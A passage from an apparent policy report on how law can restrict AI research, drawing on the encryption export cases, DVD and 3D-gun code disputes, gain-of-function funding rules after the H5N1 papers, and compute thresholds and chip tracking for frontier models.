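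Bernstein continued his lawsuit because the new rules still required people to notify the government when they posted code. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer, Tony Coppolino, promised not to enforce several provisions. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes him assuring the judge that officials did not want an email from researchers at a conference "every time they change something in an algorithm". Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional, but said Bernstein could return to court if the government seriously threatened to enforce them (McCullagh, 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*).

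Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. The trial judge held that the First Amendment did not protect encryption source code, because its function outweighed anything it expressed.

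The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed the lower court. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They said that a court should consider what the code does later, when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would then have to prove that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". Because the government had just rewritten the export rules, the court sent the case back without striking them down.

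Of the three cases, only *Junger* has an appeal ruling on speech that is still binding. It binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive or ignore it.

### Why the government relaxed the controls

The dates suggest that the courts did not prompt the first relaxation. The new Commerce rules appeared three weeks after Patel's ruling of December 1996, but the President had announced the transfer three weeks before she ruled. The government pointed this out in a later brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, and added that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy, though it had an interest in saying so.

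Commerce better explains what did change in 1996. American firms had been selling weakened software abroad, often with keys only 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The government now let firms export 56-bit products, which have about 65,000 times as many possible keys, if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover a customer's key. Few customers wanted products whose keys the American government could recover.

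Buyers could also get encryption from outside the United States. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Zimmermann's program was also available abroad, because volunteers had legally taken printed copies of a later version out of the country and scanned the pages to rebuild it. These products weakened the security case for the controls, because licensing could no longer keep strong encryption from a foreign government or criminal who wanted it. By then more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill that would have removed most of the restrictions.

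The White House announced a much larger relaxation in September 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell retail encryption products of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review. Anyone could post source code publicly if they notified the government.

The lawsuits probably influenced this change. The announcement came four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein, while the government was trying to get that ruling overturned. The panel had refused to rewrite the regulations line by line to save the lawful parts, so its ruling could end controls on commercial products as well as on source code. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) drew attention to this part of the ruling. McCullagh wrote that people credited the three cases with forcing the government to retreat, while Bernstein's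 lawyers complained that officials kept changing the rules to derail his case.

Lost sales can explain why the government relaxed export controls on retail encryption products, even without the court cases. They don't explain the separate permission for free source code as well, because no exporter made money from Snuffle, so the litigation probably mattered more there. Since 2021, the notification rule that Bernstein disliked has applied to publicly posted source code only if the cryptography is non-standard.

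While the export controls lasted, they restrained companies more than hobbyists. Software firms had products and customers to lose, so they shipped versions with weak encryption, while PGP spread without anyone's permission. Academics were somewhere in between. Junger told the court in Bernstein's case that he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules.

### DVD software and printed guns

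Since *Junger*, governments have had more success with arguments about what code does. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, helped write DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it on the magazine's website. Film studios sued him under a 1998 law that forbids distributing tools for defeating copy protection.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeal court in New York agreed that computer programs can be speech but upheld an order that made Corley take down DeCSS and stop linking to other copies. The judges reasoned that Congress had targeted the program's function. A recipe produces a meal only if someone reads it and chooses to follow it, whereas DeCSS could unlock a film for a person who understood none of its code. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a test similar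 to the one in *O'Brien*, and found the interest in preventing piracy strong enough to justify the order.

*Corley* and *Bernstein* can be reconciled. The ban in *Corley* covered a kind of tool that Congress had defined in advance, whereas in *Bernstein* officials decided case by case who could publish. A government that wants to restrict code has a better chance in court if the legislature defines exactly what is forbidden.

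Disputes over 3D-printed guns raised the same questions about something more dangerous. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down under the same munitions rules that had covered encryption, and the company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, by two votes to one, declined to suspend the rules while the case went on, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority thought a temporary loss of speech was less serious than a release that nobody could undo, which is close to Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Edith Jones dissented and called the government's action a prior restraint.

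The State Department settled with the company in 2018, and several states sued to block the release of the files. In 2020 the federal government moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the transfer. A similar bar had stopped Karn's administrative claim. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to people who are not licensed manufacturers, and that law has so far survived free-speech challenges.

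The Commerce Department's current rule on gun files is the most useful precedent for AI. Anyone may publish a discussion of how guns work, but a person needs a licence to post a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. Whether a file needs a licence thus depends on how much work a person must still do to turn it into a weapon.

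### Papers and training code

A paper has the strongest protection of anything an AI researcher might publish. In all three encryption cases, officials eventually left printed material unrestricted, even when it contained working source code. To suppress a paper on training methods, the government would have to meet the prior-restraint test that it failed in the Pentagon Papers case.

Conversation is less well protected from export rules. The rules in Bernstein's case defined "export" to include discussing controlled material with a foreign national inside the United States, or letting one look at it. Most software was exempt because of exceptions for published work and basic research. If an AI rule copied the encryption rules, which dropped those exceptions, a professor with foreign students could need a licence to hold a group meeting. Fletcher's opinion, which no longer stands, treated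 such limits as a burden on the American speaker, regardless of who was listening.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training code as well, because people write it in Python, a language other programmers can read, and discuss it with one another. They add that a court might give a company's private code less protection than an academic's, because Bernstein's case was about scholarship. In the four states where *Junger* is binding, it is already settled that the First Amendment protects source code.

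Under *Corley*, Congress could still ban code that performs a function it defines as dangerous. The government would then have to show that the ban did some good, which is difficult if the accompanying paper stays legal and a competent programmer can rebuild the code from it in an afternoon. Bernstein's English instructions were almost a word-for-word translation of his program, and the panel found them, if anything, closer to the core of free speech than the program was.

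Publishing code is also different from running it. The encryption cases were about publication and export, and American law let people use any encryption they liked within the United States. Fletcher contrasted the licence for source code with a building permit. A city could misuse building permits to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but a permit system does not regularly require people to submit their writing to an official. A permit for very large training runs would be much more like a building permit, and it would apply almost entirely to big companies. *Junger* helps researchers who publish code, but it would do little for a hobbyist forbidden to run an experiment unless a court accepted that experimenting is a form of expression.

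### Model weights

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Nobody discusses a model's parameters one by one, as cryptographers discussed the encryption program Snuffle, and researchers who study the insides of models still understand little of what the parameters do. Weights determine how a machine responds to an input, so they resemble object code, which Mark and Scher believe the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*.

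This last step is wrong because the panel did not decide whether object code is speech. Snuffle did not include any, and neither side had produced evidence about how cryptographers use it. The opinion also no longer has any force. *Corley* is the better authority, and the judges there declined to exclude a program from the First Amendment just because it needs a computer.

There are stronger reasons to doubt their conclusion. A digital recording of a symphony is also a long list of numbers that no listener could read, and a government could hardly ban it on that ground. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about records of which drugs doctors prescribe, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. Researchers do share weights to communicate. A group that claims to have found how a model stores a fact may need to release the model so others can check the claim,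 and EleutherAI published its Pythia models largely to make that kind of work possible.

One weakness of the recording analogy is that a musician chooses what to record, whereas the developer of a language model does not know what it will write next. Developers might answer that they choose the model's tone, values and refusals during fine-tuning, as an editor shapes a newspaper without writing every article. That argument is stronger for a company with a carefully trained chatbot than for a researcher whose model has had only the first stage of training, so that nobody has decided how it should behave.

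Mark and Scher offer a different comparison, to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts and foundations are not protected as speech even though the building also expresses something. But regulating a building does not stop anyone from publishing its drawings, and in Bernstein's case the government itself accepted that blueprints are a form of expression. Posting weights seems closer to handing over the building than to publishing the drawings, because a person who downloads them has a working model within minutes.

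A court that accepted weights as speech could still uphold a restriction. It would probably use intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*, if the law depended on what a model could do and not on the opinions it gave. The Supreme Court applied that test leniently in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld a law barring TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, then gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security. The government still had to explain a specific danger, China's access to data on some 170 million Americans. A rule against releasing weights that help with the design of a pathogen could meet that standard if test results supported it. A rule against all open-weight models above some size would be harder to defend, because most of the models it stopped would be harmless.

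Whether model weights count as speech may therefore matter less than Mark and Scher's discussion suggests. If weights are not speech, Congress needs little more than a rational reason to restrict them. If they are, it needs evidence and a reasonably careful definition, which a sensible legislature would want anyway. The difference would matter to an independent developer mainly when a rule was vague or an official was slow, because only a speaker could use the arguments that won Bernstein his case.

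### Model outputs

The First Amendment is more relevant to the text and images a model produces. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect this output as the speech of the person using the model, just as a painting is the expression of the painter and not the brush. They doubt that a model has speech rights of its own. The Supreme Court has extended free speech rights to corporations, but it did so because corporations are associations of people.

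The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar, points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its foreign writers had no such rights themselves. Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite side in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*.

In May 2025, a trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,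 so her ruling remained preliminary. It concerned a company's liability for a product, not a ban on publishing.

Courts have been more willing to protect a person who uses AI to say something. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of her 2024 presidential campaign. California then passed a law against deceptive election videos of this kind, and a federal judge struck it down in 2025 because it violated the First Amendment.

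Licensing models could be harder if their outputs are protected speech. Officials would judge a model's safety largely by reading what it writes, and Mark and Scher accept that a court might see a required test as regulation of content. The requirement would then have to survive strict scrutiny, which means serving a compelling purpose and restricting little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule against instructions for biological weapons could pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching even peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations, to groups the government had listed as terrorist organisations.

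Independent researchers often publish model outputs as evidence, for instance to show that a company's model gives dangerous medical advice. An article that quotes a chatbot is the researcher's own speech, so the researcher would not need to show that the chatbot's output also counts as speech.

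## Bird flu experiments and control through funding and publication review

A government that pays for research can refuse to support experiments it considers too dangerous, without prosecuting anyone or asking a court to stop a publication. The American government has used its grants this way in virology since 2014, after a dispute over two papers on bird flu. The Dutch government responded to the same dispute by demanding an export licence for one of the papers.

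### The experiments and the advisory board

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although it rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories tried to learn which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could look for those changes in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The groups were led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo.

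Both groups used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Fouchier's group altered the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air between cages. Kawaoka's group made a hybrid of H5N1 and the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. In both experiments, the ferrets that caught the new viruses through the air survived. Virologists call this kind of work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus or microbe a new ability.

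Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka had sent his to Nature. Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on research that others could misuse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

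The American government had paid for both studies, but the board could only advise. It had no legal power over the articles, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop similar experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year.

The board had wanted approved scientists to receive the full methods privately. A World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's on 2 May (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*), and Science published Fouchier's in June.

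The review therefore delayed the papers by some months and kept no methods secret in the end. Even the delay was possible only because two journals and two research groups cooperated. AI researchers often post papers online before any editor sees them, so a similar board would usually learn of a dangerous method at the same time as everyone else.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate surprised the Dutch government, and officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had, according to slides hosted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament on 7 March 2012 that Fouchier needed a permit to send the details outside the European Union. The requirement came from an EU regulation on goods and knowledge with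 both civilian and military uses. The government interpreted sending a manuscript to a journal in Washington as an export of technology.

The regulation exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier thought his work qualified. But he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for publishing without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

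Erasmus MC then challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. It held that judges should read the exemptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier was right. It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Erasmus MC had already applied for a licence and received one. Scientists may therefore have to disobey the rule and risk prosecution in order to challenge it in court.

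Export law applied to Fouchier regardless of who had paid for his experiments, so it could have covered an amateur too. In the United States, requiring an export licence before publication would have raised the problem of prior restraint.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers with other funding to pause such experiments voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

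The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review. If a proposal seemed likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic virus, a panel of officials considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The panel reviewed only a few projects in its first five years, partly because the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided whether to refer it.

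President Biden's administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it on 5 May (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

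The policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted on 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one.
- It could have significant negative consequences for society.

A single national panel must review experiments that might produce one of these outcomes, and it should normally decide within 90 days. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current grants and any new federal life-science money for up to five years. A false statement could also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. That law lets the government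 recover three times its losses.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the policy and, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But the suspension has also stopped work that few people associate with pandemics. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated, according to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The report quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of risky experiments. He thinks the wording leaves so much uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

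Those projects were still on hold in late November 2026. One passage of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. After the earlier date had passed, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed no NIH guidance and described the projects as paused until it arrives.

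### Research without federal money

Section 5 of the 2025 order covers experiments that the federal government does not fund. It gave the White House science office 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" them. If officials lacked the necessary powers, they had to send the president a proposal for legislation by the same date.

The July 2026 policy did not extend the ban to privately funded gain-of-function research. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work by American organisations would take a new statute, and leaves the options to a working group. On 17 November, more than eighteen months after the order, the research was still outside the ban, and a newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the group's work as still to come.

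The policy reaches some private work through universities. If a university takes any federal money for life sciences, it has to check all its life-science research and report risky privately funded projects to the government every year. The policy "strongly encourages" the university to stop dangerous ones. An institution with no federal funding has no duty to report, though ignoring the policy may count against it if it later applies for a grant.

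A dispute in 2022 showed why officials wanted these reports. Researchers at Boston University combined the original Covid virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant and tested the result in mice. NIH officials said the university should have told them beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that NIH grants had only helped develop the tools. Boston's public health commission had, however, approved the experiment under city rules.

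Some federal rules also apply to private laboratories. Anyone in the United States who keeps certain pathogens must register with the government, whoever pays for the work. The order also calls for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen what customers buy. NIH has told its grant holders to buy only from suppliers that follow a new screening policy by July 2027. If those suppliers screen every order to keep their federally funded customers, they will screen private customers too.

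A government could try something similar in AI by requiring grant holders to rent computing power only from cloud companies that check all their customers. That would affect some independent researchers who had never applied for a grant, but not those using computers they already own.

### Why funding conditions are easier to defend in court

The US government does not have to pay for every lawful activity. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped doctors in a federal family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government had declined to fund this speech but had not forbidden it, because doctors could still give the advice outside the programme. By the same logic, refusing a virologist a grant does not forbid her research, because she can look for other money and publish whatever she finds.

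This power has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its programme would pay for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme.

A funding agency also takes a greater legal risk when it restricts what its funded scientists can publish than when it refuses to pay for an experiment. Stanford University wanted a federal contract for artificial heart research but objected to a clause requiring official approval before its scientists published preliminary results. A federal trial judge held in 1991 that the clause violated the First Amendment.

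The 2025 order goes beyond the funded project in one respect, by requiring grant recipients to certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous research abroad that breaks the order, even with their own money. A university could compare this with the AIDS case, but it would first have to persuade a court that doing an experiment is a form of expression, which is an unsettled question.

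That uncertainty also means a direct ban on experiments might survive a legal challenge. Governments already regulate laboratory work for safety, and a rule about handling a virus does not stop anyone from writing about it. The advantage of a funding condition is that the government can impose it largely under powers it already has and defend it as a choice about spending. But that defense depends on people being free to refuse the money, so the condition cannot bind a company, charity or hobbyist that takes none.

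### Rights to research in Europe and under the UN covenant

The American Constitution does not mention research. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom must be respected. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law.

Article 13 is not absolute, despite its wording. Under Article 52, a limit on research must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the freedom intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and either serve a public interest the EU recognises or protect other people's rights. A ban on experiments likely to produce a pandemic virus could probably meet these conditions. A ban on all research into more efficient AI training would be harder to justify, because a court would ask whether a narrower rule could achieve the same thing.

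The EU's highest court enforced the article in 2020, when it ruled that Hungary had violated academic freedom with a law that made Central European University move most of its teaching to Vienna. That case concerned a university's ability to operate, so it offers little guidance on dangerous experiments. Fouchier's case could have tested the Charter more directly, since the licence requirement came from an EU regulation, but the appeal court disposed of it on other grounds.

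The other main protection is Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. States that join it promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". Article 4 lets them limit this freedom only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the right, and only to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".

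The UN committee that oversees the covenant said in 2020 that the right to take part in science belongs to ordinary people as well as professionals. Its opinion would help an amateur AI researcher, but it does not bind national courts. China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so an American researcher could not rely on the covenant.

Neither text obliges a government to fund a particular experiment, so funding conditions are relatively safe from legal challenge in Europe as well. When a government goes beyond funding conditions, American law makes it very hard to stop a paper but gives no clear right to do the experiment. European and international law expressly protects research but lets governments weigh that freedom against other interests, including when they control publication.

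### How far a funding condition would reach in AI

A condition on AI grants could cover only the funded project, or it could reach much further and, like parts of the virology policy, cover everything done at an institution that takes public money.

For individual projects, the best evidence is still Hao and colleagues' count, in which 15% of papers listed funders and about 85% of those had government money. Public funding is therefore visible in

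0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 13% of papers.

If the papers that listed no funder had public support as often as those that did, the share would be 85%. The true share is probably much lower, because funders usually require an acknowledgement, so a missing one often means there was no grant. But conference papers sometimes omit acknowledgements, so 13% is almost certainly too low. A reasonable guess is between a quarter and a half. The figure for independent research alone would be higher, since the sample includes company papers, which rarely have grants.

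A condition on whole institutions would cover much more research. In the same count, 95% of the papers that didn't come from companies had senior authors at universities. Almost every research university takes some public money, so if all governments imposed the condition, they could cover nearly all of those papers. If the United States acted alone, it would cover its own universities and the foreign groups it funds.

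These percentages are based on papers, so they exclude hobbyists such as kaiokendev, who post their methods online and need no grant. Funding rules would also not apply to a volunteer collective that relies on donated computing, unless the donor was a government.

Public computing gives a government influence over fewer but larger projects. Most academic experiments run on a handful of graphics processors and don't need a national supercomputer. But access to a public machine can matter a great deal to groups outside universities. In 2023 the start-up Together and several academic and non-profit partners, including EleutherAI, trained a family of open language models called RedPajama-INCITE on Summit, a supercomputer at a US government laboratory. The government could have required them to get its approval for the project before using the machine.

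Officials would still have to say which AI research they would not fund. The virology policy offers little help because it exempts purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. A scientist may use federal money to build software that designs new pathogens, but not to make a dangerous one in the laboratory. An AI policy modelled on the seven outcomes might refuse money for any project likely to make a powerful model cheaper to train. That would cover much of ordinary academic work on training methods, just as the virology suspension affected tuberculosis research.

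Conditions on research grants would have little effect on the largest AI companies, because any grant is tiny beside their own investment. Government contracts give officials a little more influence. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but a company could give up that money if the conditions threatened its main business. University groups have fewer other sources of funding, and they do much of the independent checking of company models. Some researchers who lost their grants would probably take jobs at those companies and continue the same work there, but publish less of it.

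## Computing thresholds and other controls on large-scale AI investment

The largest AI companies don't need research grants, but they do need hardware that a government can find and count. They train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The European Union and three American states have therefore set compute thresholds that trigger legal duties. A researcher with eight good chips would need about a century to reach the lowest of the main thresholds.

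### Few makers and traceable sales

Sastry and colleagues point out that, besides counting chips, officials can easily measure and verify the computing power the chips provide. The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors could recognise an AI chip by this memory and by its circuits for multiplying matrices, so they could track AI chips without tracking every phone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

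Sales records show where most of the chips went. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

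Ownership records do not show where the chips are. Epoch has located only 15% of them, although it did not look for small sites. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A government could also require private companies to do some of the checking. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), compares this to airlines' duty to verify their passenger lists. Cloud companies could similarly check who rents thousands of chips.

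Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis, and a shop that sells one has no reason to record how the buyer will use it. The records that expose industrial investment therefore contain little about hobbyists.

### How detection falls with size

The next table combines estimates from Scher and colleagues and from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last row relies on *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s.

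| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Outward signs | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, transmission lines | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Unclear |
| Below 100 | Below 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Difficult |
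| 8 | 0.01 MW | None | Effectively undetectable |

Cooling equipment explains much of the drop. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual from above. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as hotels and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

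Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested whether a program could identify data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, the smallest of which was a university cluster. Four misses are too few to establish an exact limit, and an intelligence agency may do better than one researcher with public images.

Electricity use becomes less informative at about the same scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. Between 10,000 and 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts. Many ordinary businesses use that much too, so an investigator looking for 100 hidden H100s would have to search millions of electricity customers.

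These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that a state could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 chips, each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, and train one model across several of them. It therefore favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

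Other evidence could help detect deliberate concealment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so their suppliers' documents may reveal a secret site. It adds that a very scattered network would need many accomplices, any of whom could reveal it.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty timetable based on these differences. Authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 would take two years, and authorities would never register single chips. Nobody has tried this timetable, and it assumes that governments prepare before the treaty begins.

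### What the threshold laws require

The four laws require developers to disclose information, assess risks and report serious incidents. None of them bans training a large model. The table shows which developers they cover.

| Law | Main threshold | Revenue test | Universities and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Exempts models made and used solely for scientific research |
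| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Covers individuals, but only above the threshold |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year | The bill passed in 2025 exempted academic research at accredited universities |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Covers individuals; no university exemption in its definitions |

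The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. A developer can try to show that its model does not pose this risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

The EU law exempts models that people develop and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to its preamble, people who develop models for non-professional purposes also need not comply with the duties on general-purpose models. A university group that posts an open-weight model for businesses to use would find it harder to argue that research was the model's sole purpose.

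The EU also has a lower tier with lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model belongs in this tier. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws follow in January 2027, though Illinois delays its audits and some other duties until 2028. The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard".

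Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every developer above 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when it releases a model and report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills someone, within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

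A non-profit with no revenue would avoid the heavier duties even if a donor gave it enough computing power to cross the threshold. The Illinois definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a state university might argue that the law doesn't cover it. California's law also tries to expand independent research by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California may host.

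The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The order required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it set a lower threshold of 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later Trump order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

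### What eight chips can do in a year

Suppose a small research group owns eight H100s and runs them day and night at 40% of their peak speed, a realistic rate for well-tuned training. In a year they would perform

8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²³ FLOP.

The group would need about 100 years to reach the EU's main threshold and about 1,000 years to reach the American one. Scher and colleagues assume, more generously, that the chips run at half of their higher peak speed for less precise arithmetic. Eight H100s would then still need about 40 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 400 to reach 10²⁶.

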